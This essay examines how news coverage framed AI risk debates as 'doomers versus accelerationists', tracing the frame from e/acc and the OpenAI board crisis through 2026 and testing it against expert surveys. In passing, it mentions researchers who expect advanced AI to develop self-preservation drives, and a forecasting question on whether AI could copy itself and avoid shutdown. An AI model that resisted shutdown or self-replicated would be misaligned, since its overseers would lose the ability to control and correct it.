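# Explaining AI safety without the "doomers versus accelerationists" story

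## Where the two-camp story of AI came from

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people in the field measure the failures of today's systems, while others try to prevent catastrophes that far more capable systems might cause. Existential risk is the risk of the worst of these, human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about how large that risk is, how soon it might arrive, and what to do about it.

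Since late 2023, a lot of news coverage has described the disagreement about AI as a fight between "doomers" and "accelerationists". A doomer is someone who worries that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable. The word is often hostile, though some people happily apply it to themselves. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with little or no regulation. Their name spread from effective accelerationism, or "e/acc" (pronounced "e-ack"), an online movement that began in 2022. Journalists also call them "boosters" or "boomers", the latter a play on "doomer" that has nothing to do with age.

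The two-camp frame presents the AI debate as a dispute between two groups, whatever they are called. It implies that these groups account for most of the argument and hold opposite views on both the danger and the policy, so that you can infer a person's view of regulation from their view of the danger. Logically, neither view determines the other. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still want strict rules for AI in courts or hospitals, while someone who fears extinction can think regulation would do nothing to prevent it.

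### A joke on Twitter and two open letters

*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, dates e/acc to May 2022, when someone writing as "Beff Jezos" announced it online. That July, Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, "Bayeslord", published a manifesto. The Free Press reproduced bullet points from it, including "You cannot stop the acceleration" and "You might as well embrace it". The pair also hosted live audio chats on Twitter, which at first drew fewer than ten people.

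Roose wrote in his New York Times column *The Automation Race* that e/acc began as "a cheeky response" to effective altruism, an older movement that promoted data-driven charitable giving and later took up the fear that powerful AI could destroy humanity. Members of e/acc bonded over their scorn for "decels" (decelerationists) and "doomers", their names for people who worry about AI safety and regulators who want to slow things down. So the accelerationists were already using hostile names for their opponents before most newspaper readers had heard of either group. They also used the story of two sides to recruit. In the Independent's paraphrase of their pitch, they asked "So: whose side are you on?" after describing a boxing match between the champions of progress and the forces of doom.

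People worried about AI drew publicity of their own in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Elon Musk signed, along with other technology executives and academics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in Time, calling for a worldwide shutdown of AI development, with airstrikes on foreign data centers if necessary. By 12 April, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) was introducing readers to "AI's Rival Factions", some of whom thought it imperative to race ahead while others saw an existential risk. Most of the two-camp frame was therefore in place seven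 months before people applied it to the crisis at OpenAI.

A second open letter followed in May. Its single sentence began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 scientists and executives signed, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the companies behind the statement paused its own work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the signatories. Yet before the year ended, writers were portraying him as a man in a hurry to develop AI.

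That October, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that named the accelerationists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints."

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman. The only reason the board gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it offered no examples. Over the next few days, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to join him, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days of his firing, Altman was chief executive again.

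Bajekal (2023), in *CEO of the Year 2023*, a long profile for Time, presented Altman's firing mainly as a matter of broken trust. People familiar with the board's discussions said that Altman played colleagues off against one another and tried to make sure information flowed through him. The board denied that it had fallen out with him over product safety, the pace of research or how OpenAI sold its technology. But the directors never published examples of the lack of candor they alleged, and people speculated that the cause was a personal vendetta, an ideological dispute or incompetence.

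Reporters that week had good reason to suspect a fight about safety, but very little evidence that such a fight had led to Altman's firing. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who voted to fire Altman, was openly worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Helen Toner, another director, was a prominent figure in effective altruism. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) relayed reports that Altman had confronted Toner over an academic paper he thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic. Bajekal's sources confirmed the quarrel and said that Altman had then tried to push Toner off the board. They said that the episode did not spur the firing, but was one of several incidents that convinced the directors they could not supervise a chief executive they did not trust.

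### Doomers and boomers

The Economist published *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) on Sunday 19 November, while Altman was still out as OpenAI's chief executive, under the line "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". Although the magazine admitted that the reasons for the board's loss of confidence "are unclear", a few paragraphs later it explained the events as "the most dramatic manifestation yet of a wider divide in Silicon Valley".

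Many later definitions of the two camps resemble The Economist's. Doomers, it wrote, believe that AI left unchecked poses an existential risk "and hence" favor stricter regulation. That "hence" is the only link it gives between the danger and the policy. Boomers "play down fears of an AI apocalypse" and stress the progress AI could bring. The magazine then identified the boomers' worldview with effective accelerationism. It placed the researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and start-ups such as Hugging Face and Mistral AI near the boomers because they had argued for less restrictive regulation, which is a much milder position than wanting no guardrails at all.

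The article's more interesting argument was about money. Doomers tended to be wealthy early leaders with proprietary models, while boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. Strict rules might therefore suit the leaders, while open models might help other firms reach the frontier. This explanation doesn't depend on what anyone sincerely believes about extinction, and it fits some firms better than others. The Economist noted that Meta, a giant, had released its models openly and that Apple was saying almost nothing about AI. Microsoft was worried about safety, "but not as doomery", and Altman "seemed to have sympathy with both groups".

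Shear, whom the board had just put in charge of OpenAI, did not fit the two-camp story either. In a Twitter post that August, which Dazed (2023) reprinted in its guide to the two sides, he had called himself a "doomer" about the attempt to build human-level AI and "basically e/acc" on every other subject.

### How the frame spread

The Economist popularized the rhyme, but others told the same story at the same time. Lichtenberg's (2023) Fortune article that Sunday, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, already set accelerationists against doomers. Within a day, The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* had repeated The Economist's version in South Korea.

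Some retellings changed The Economist's account. The Week's *OpenAI*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, left out the magazine's admission that the reasons were unclear and added that the board "seems to be in the doomer camp". *People disagree about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, from the American public radio network NPR, borrowed the magazine's two terms and asked David Kiron, an editor at MIT Sloan Management Review, to define them. Kiron said doomers worried about technical problems, malicious users, declining human creativity and the future of relationships, but extinction did not come up. An NPR listener and an Economist reader could have learned quite different meanings of "doomer" in the same week. When asked whether the US government was a doomer, Kiron said it was trying "to straddle the line".

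Some journalists noticed this framing at the time. The Australian site Crikey observed that commentators, lacking information about the firing, had "jemmied" it into the fight between technology's optimists and its doomers. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* described the contest between altruists and accelerationists as how "the media have framed it". In an essay for the University of Edinburgh, Gina Helfrich pointed out that boomers and doomers both believe artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a human across most tasks, is imminent, which plenty of other people reject.

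The story spread despite such doubts. On 30 November, the Columbia Journalism Review went through several theories of the firing, including a rumored research breakthrough, before turning to "two schools of thought" about AI's dangers. In December, Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* promised in its subtitle to explain the "accel/decel" split "at the heart of" the power struggle. The article reported that Shear and Microsoft's chief executive had both said the firing was not about safety, and that its cause "remains a mystery". It then argued that safety was probably the underlying reason anyway, given that Sutskever was known to fear AI's dangers and that OpenAI staff had earlier left over safety to found Anthropic. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but it moves from what people believed to what they must have done, a step the two-camp story makes easy.

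The New York Times ran Roose's column on 10 December 2023, the same day the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World summarised it. Roose wrote of a "battle" between e/acc and the effective altruists, and opened with a party in a San Francisco nightclub where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". He used the two-camp frame with some care, calling the battle "one of many quasi-religious schisms" in the city's AI scene, and had at first dismissed e/acc as a fringe novelty. By then, though, Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had taken up e/acc. The religious comparison also caught on. Farrell's essay *The Singularity is Nigh!*, commissioned by The Economist, treated e/acc and the doomers as the two halves of a schism.

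In January 2024 the British magazine Prospect ran a column by Ethan Zuckerman under a headline about "two warring visions". Zuckerman wrote that a debate between doomers and accelerationists "appeared" to be at the center of the boardroom drama. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute where Zuckerman was a faculty associate, promoted the column with less caution, saying the power struggle between the two "will define the way this world-changing technology evolves". Yet the two-camp frame drew readers to an argument that belonged to neither camp. Zuckerman ended by asking whose knowledge AI systems absorb and whose they leave out, and urged readers to attend to harms from systems already in use.

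By then, the two-camp story had become a common way to introduce the subject. The standfirst of *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), a New Yorker article, sets people who think machine intelligence "will transform humanity for the better" against others who "fear it may destroy us". In February 2025, Forbes ran the headline *AI Doomers Versus AI Accelerationists Locked In Battle For Future Of Humanity*. After OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed public, MIT Technology Review published an article that again paired doomers with "a competing camp of AI accelerationists". Its author reposted it in Obsolete as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

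We found no content analysis that counts how often the two-camp frame appears across a sample of news stories. These examples show that prominent outlets in several countries used it, but it could have shaped half of AI coverage or a twentieth.

### The return of the frame in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to the newsletter writer Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

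Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but not fake. Researchers inside the laboratories see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In Coxon's view, private companies should not make that decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was "correct". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

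The two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether someone who believes in it should keep working at a company that builds the technology. The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" don't explain this disagreement, because both men are doomers by the usual definition.

The labels nevertheless returned within a week, with "boosters" replacing "boomers". On 15 September, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) listed the main figures in the "global fight", pairing Dario Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. Amodei, the article's leading "doomer", runs Anthropic, the company Coxon had just left because it was racing ahead. A guide from the news agency AFP, which ran as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), did place "a cautious middle" between its "warring camps".

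The labels also served partisan purposes. When TIME (2026) put the subject on its cover, *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, attacked the magazine for "AI alarmism" and for hiding funding ties behind the push for regulation. Townhall filed the article under the keyword "AI doomerism". From the left, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in The Intercept, objected to the "binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption", arguing that it draws attention away from data centers, AI in warfare and the executives getting rich.

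Prospect returned to the theme on 28 September. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd again found "two incompatible visions" of the future, but unlike Zuckerman's column, the article focused less on who belonged to which side than on how unevenly people imagine the two outcomes. Enthusiasts describe cured diseases and life beyond Earth in rich detail, whereas the public hears about "loss of control over superintelligence" in abstractions and probabilities. NPR had passed The Economist's two terms on to its listeners in 2023, but two days before Mudd's article, McQue (2026) told them in *The AI safety debate is confusing* that the dispute was "not a clash between two opposing sides".

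## Checking whether the labels fit what people believe

You can test whether the AI dispute really has two opposing sides by asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how capable they expect AI to become and what they want done about it, then checking whether their answers cluster into two groups. If they do, "doomer" and "accelerationist" are crude but useful labels. Otherwise, readers who learn the labels will guess wrong about what people believe.

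### AFP's ten names

The AFP guide that eNCA ran in September 2026 puts ten people on two lists. Its doomers are Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The people it calls "diametrically opposed" to them are Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, Jensen Huang, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

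The lists are a fairly good guide to who is alarmed. All five doomers have warned the public about AI. Huang calls talk of extinction nonsense, LeCun has dismissed it for years, and AFP reports that Andreessen, Sacks and their allies call the other side a doomsday "cult".

Estimates of AI risk don't fit neatly into two camps. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. That puts Hinton about as far from Yudkowsky, his supposed ally, as from LeCun. Even this comparison is shaky, because there is no standard method for producing these figures. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, so two people who give different numbers may be estimating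 different things.

Beliefs about how capable AI will become don't separate the camps well either. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a forecast quoted in *Introducing LEAP*. An accelerationist could have made the same prediction. Hinton and Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with people from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, speeding up progress further. People who take that possibility seriously evidently work both inside and outside AI companies.

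The people listed as doomers disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide shutdown, which would go much further than the pause Tegmark's institute asked for. Amodei's company, Anthropic, keeps building advanced models and is preparing to sell shares to the public. AFP doesn't say what Hinton or Bengio want done.

The other list has a different problem. AFP seems to have used two criteria to decide who belongs on it. It includes LeCun for his opinion of the danger, without mentioning what he thinks of regulation. Tan is there for his view of regulation, since he argues that small companies can't absorb the cost of safety rules. You could accept Tan's argument and still think AI is very dangerous.

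AFP's "cautious middle" doesn't help much, because it contains only companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. AFP describes OpenAI as warning of AI's dangers "while still accelerating", which would describe Anthropic equally well. The guide has no category for a university researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%.

AFP's lists describe one contest well, the political fight over American AI regulation. Andreessen and his allies fund political action committees that support lawmakers who promote AI growth, and Anthropic leads an effort to match their spending. But it is a mistake to infer from that fight what people in AI believe.

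### Hopeful and worried at once

Surveys are better evidence of what people believe than the views of ten famous people. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

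Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So about a third of all respondents (48.4% of 68.3%) were both hopeful on balance and seriously worried, and neither "doomer" nor "accelerationist" describes them.

Across the whole sample, 57.8% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and well over half of those researchers expected things to go well on balance. Among researchers who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 58.6% also gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

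Researchers' views on speed were also mixed. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 4.8% chose "much slower" and 15.6% "much faster". About 80% chose the current speed or a little slower or faster. In a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That share and the 38% who favored faster progress add up to more than 100%, so some researchers presumably wanted both.

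These figures may be unreliable, since about 15% of the people contacted took part, and they are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Respondents put an even chance of human-level machines 34 years away when Grace and colleagues asked how likely such machines were by given years, but 17 years away when asked in which year given probabilities would be reached. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

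Such examples could change how many respondents reach a 5% threshold, so I would treat "a third" as a rough estimate. The finding that many respondents hold mixed views looks more reliable, because 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" when the group's *FAQ* appeared in October 2025. In another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are.

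More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe here. Both are far short of extinction, so these numbers are not estimates of p(doom). The kinds of risk the experts feared are more relevant to the labels. Even with practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Newspapers usually associate the first two with doomers and the last two with their critics on the left, but this panel worried about all five.

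The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Weeks later, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

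The same rapid progress is also the source of most of the hope. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with 1.65 million if it advances slowly. Medians from separate rounds can't prove that the same people hold both views, as the answers to Grace and colleagues' survey can. Still, an expert who accepted both forecasts would have good reason to both want and fear faster AI.

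### The evidence for two camps

Some research does find two clusters of opinion. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to take a survey. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field called these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

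Views on policy followed the same pattern. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build it averaged 1.8. These results give some support to The Economist's "hence", since people's beliefs about AI's danger do tend to go with how fast they want it developed.

Correlated answers don't show that experts belong to two groups. Answers would correlate in the same way if everyone stood somewhere along a single spectrum, with most people near the middle. Some of the correlations may also be modest. Field's diagram links two beliefs once their correlation reaches 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

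In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those respondents fit neither camp, but their position is coherent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want people working on it.

Safety researchers stood out on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But they made up only 9% of the sample, around ten people, and most came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Averages near 3 could hide opposing groups among everyone else, so Field's data neither establish nor rule out two camps. *The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless cites Field for "two polarized camps" among experts.

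For a second study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, researchers deliberately recruited two camps of 11 people, one concerned about AI and one skeptical. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. The two groups spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, arguing and looking for questions that might change their minds. The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

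This is good evidence that the disagreement is real and hard to resolve. Participants could summarize the other group's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain it. But the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how many experts hold either view.

The skeptics weren't accelerationists either. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Many of them still found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high.

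*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, likewise traces most disagreement about AI risk to different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and comparatively little to morals. It sorts the arguments into optimistic and pessimistic from the outset, so it can't show how many sides there are, but its findings are evidence against stories in which one side cares about humanity and the other doesn't.

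Researchers who looked for dividing lines without first assigning sides have found different ones. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Opinion split between the leading laboratories and the universities, with academics more skeptical of explosive growth. In LEAP's first three rounds, by contrast, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts as groups, but individuals disagreed widely, so you can't infer someone's camp from their profession. The two results are compatible, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies.

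### Who the labels leave out

In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argued that most opponents of the doomers are skeptics about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) rather than optimists about AI. He called these skeptics "normalizers" and said they have the same arguments about AI that they had about crypto or social media, with some worried about bias or monopoly and others hoping to get rich. He also thought few safety advocates believe humanity is doomed, and noted that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

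Yglesias offered this as an impression from months of reading and conversation. Field's survey gives it some support: 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Opinion may have shifted since. By spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI exists, and expected it around 2050 if so. That date is later than Amodei expects but earlier than a normalizer would expect.

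Critics who concentrate on present harms fit the labels even less well. In her November 2023 essay *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, Helfrich set out a third view, rejecting both camps' belief that general AI was imminent. She considered existential risk largely a distraction and wanted regulators to deal with models' biases, their water and carbon footprints, and the psychological damage to gig workers who clean up their output. Her confidence that general AI was nowhere near holds up less well today than her list of harms, which doesn't depend on any forecast.

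Once this third group is included, who agrees with whom depends on the issue. Helfrich agrees with the doomers that regulation is needed and with the boomers that extinction risk is a distraction. The doomers and boomers agree with each other, and disagree with Helfrich, on whether general AI is close. Someone who follows only one of these arguments will misjudge who agrees in the other two.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation, such as regulation, professional habits and slow-moving organizations. Many AI chief executives score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities because they too expect superintelligence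 to overcome the bottlenecks. People who treat existing institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, score low on the first and high on the second.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves where both scores are high. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that reformed institutions and a more resilient society matter at least as much as the models. They drew the chart to announce their own research organization, and it presents their position a little favorably. The chart is still useful because it puts people whom AFP calls diametrically opposed in the same corner, for a reason unrelated to their optimism or fear.

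The labels also leave out researchers who measure what AI systems do wrong and make no forecast of doom. When Grace and colleagues asked about safety research, their examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, proving that software behaves as specified and detecting bias. None of this work requires a p(doom), though it may be the work most likely to change the minds of people who have one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the questions most likely to change minds was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics, who were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments, would take such a finding seriously. If the testers found no such ability, the concerned group would worry less.

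## Deciding whether to refuse the two-camp frame

You can tell fairly well who is alarmed about AI from the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist", but not what anyone wants done about it. That counts against the labels, but a crude label may be worth using if it helps people follow a subject they would otherwise skip. The choice depends on how the two-camp frame affects its audience.

### How sorting changes an argument

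*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes a detailed case against this kind of frame, though it mainly discusses a different pair of camps. In the stereotype, "AI ethics" researchers care about harms such as biased software and mistreated workers, while "AI safety" researchers care about machines that escape human control. The two groups clashed in March 2023, when ethics researchers criticized the Future of Life Institute's pause letter for dwelling on speculative dangers and ignoring harm the industry was already doing. The extended abstract of the same title applies the paper's general lessons to the tension between e/acc and more cautious views.

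The hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities was real. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

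Bristow and colleagues take their main idea, ideological sorting, from research on political conflict. Sorting forces people's opinions into mutually exclusive groups, so that knowing one of a person's opinions seems enough to predict the rest. Where there is little sorting, people who disagree on one question often agree on the next. Some of them become "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with a group they are expected to oppose and who help each group understand the other. Heavy sorting makes such people rarer and stereotypes easier to believe.

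A false story about two camps could sort people into them by changing what they are willing to say. A researcher might think extinction very unlikely but want companies to test their models before release. If her colleagues treat testing as a doomer cause, she may keep quiet. Some of those colleagues may privately agree with her and keep quiet for the same reason, each believing they are alone, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The field would then look as divided to outsiders as the story had claimed. Bristow and colleagues also fear that political parties will adopt the camps, deadlocking regulation and creating another culture war.

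This is a plausible mechanism, but they support it with general research on conflict and comparisons with climate change and Covid-19. They don't measure whether reading about two AI camps changes anyone's opinions. They say that ethics and safety researchers do have real disagreements about how likely uncontrollable AI is and whose interests should come first. They also note that talk of existential risk can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful, whether or not the risk is real, and that some ethics researchers want the safety side to admit this.

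They make five suggestions for bridging the divide:

- Governments and other institutions can give different teams responsibility for different harms, so that no single office has to choose between them.
- Researchers from rival traditions can work together on things they both want, such as legal protection for people who test AI systems independently.
- Where a disputed claim is empirical, someone should test it. One example is the claim that existential risk takes money and attention away from present harms.
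- Individuals can act as surprising validators.
- Companies and governments can bring the public into decisions through citizens' assemblies and similar processes.

Most of these are jobs for institutions, but anyone explaining AI safety can look for surprising validators to quote. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI's abilities, became one two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone within five years. But he also defended Coxon against false claims about his career and said Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the laboratories were thinking, which readers who saw Marcus as an "anti-doomer" would not have expected. Marcus complained that the media too rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he was guessing.

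### "Doomer" as a line of attack

Some people who think the fear of AI is overblown also object to presenting the story as a choice between extremes. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls the choice between an AI that saves everyone and an AI that kills everyone a "false dichotomy" that leaves the public with science fiction. Its author, who had earlier written a book about hostility to Big Tech, blames the news market. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as one on best cases. In an analysis of British coverage from early 2023, only 13% of headlines concerned positive uses of AI.

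The essay tells journalists to "break the binary" about the future, but it then divides people into optimists, who build, and doomsayers, who try to stop them "by any means necessary". It attributes a long list of proposals to the doomsayers' logic, from making developers legally liable for harm to air strikes on data centers. Liability is an ordinary tool of regulation, but readers who accept the list as one package may hear a legislator's proposal for a liability law as a call for air strikes.

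The author gives journalists three good questions to ask about any warning: who is issuing it, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for their work. But the author asks these questions only about the people who are worried. Johnston (2026) asked similar questions about their opponents in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", another that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and a third that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a while and spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed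 political groups. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

Because Johnston chose accounts that were already pushing this message, his sample can't show how much criticism of AI safety comes from the industry. The 10,000 tweets cover all nine lines of attack, so the total is not a count of how often "doomer" was used. The spike is consistent with a coordinated campaign, but sincere critics would also have posted more in a week when Coxon was getting heavy news coverage. Johnston plainly sympathizes with the people under attack, although he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve skepticism for it.

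Johnston's examples still show how the label can work in a political fight. The Economist used "hence" to present support for regulation as a result of fearing extinction. The attackers in his sample reason in the opposite direction, claiming that anyone who wants rules must belong to a doomsday cult. This trick depends on readers already assuming that fear and regulation go together, which they learn from the two-camp frame.

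In 2024, Bristow and colleagues thought party politics had not entirely taken over the divide between AI ethics and AI safety, but they feared it might. Two years later, Johnston described attacks that tied AI safety to the left and involved the White House. These attacks look like the partisan capture Bristow and colleagues feared, though in a related dispute over whether to regulate AI at all. Newspapers didn't necessarily cause this by writing about doomers, since companies facing regulation have reason to call its supporters extremists whatever words the press uses. But some readers now know "doomer" mainly as an insult, even when a writer means it as a neutral description.

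### Shortcuts for busy people

Most people will never read a survey of AI researchers or the text of a bill. Defenders of simple labels can reply that without them, people would often have no idea of the debate at all. Political science gives this argument some support. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed California voters about five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Badly informed voters who had access to certain widely available shortcuts voted much as relatively well-informed voters did.

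A voter who can't follow a measure on car insurance can still learn a lot from whether insurers support it, because insurers know what the measure would do to them. "Doomer" is less useful because it describes someone's fears, and the reader has to guess what that person thinks of a bill. "The chipmakers oppose this bill and the unions support it" is just as quick to read and much more informative. So Lupia's result is a good argument for giving people shortcuts, but not for using "doomer" and "accelerationist" as those shortcuts.

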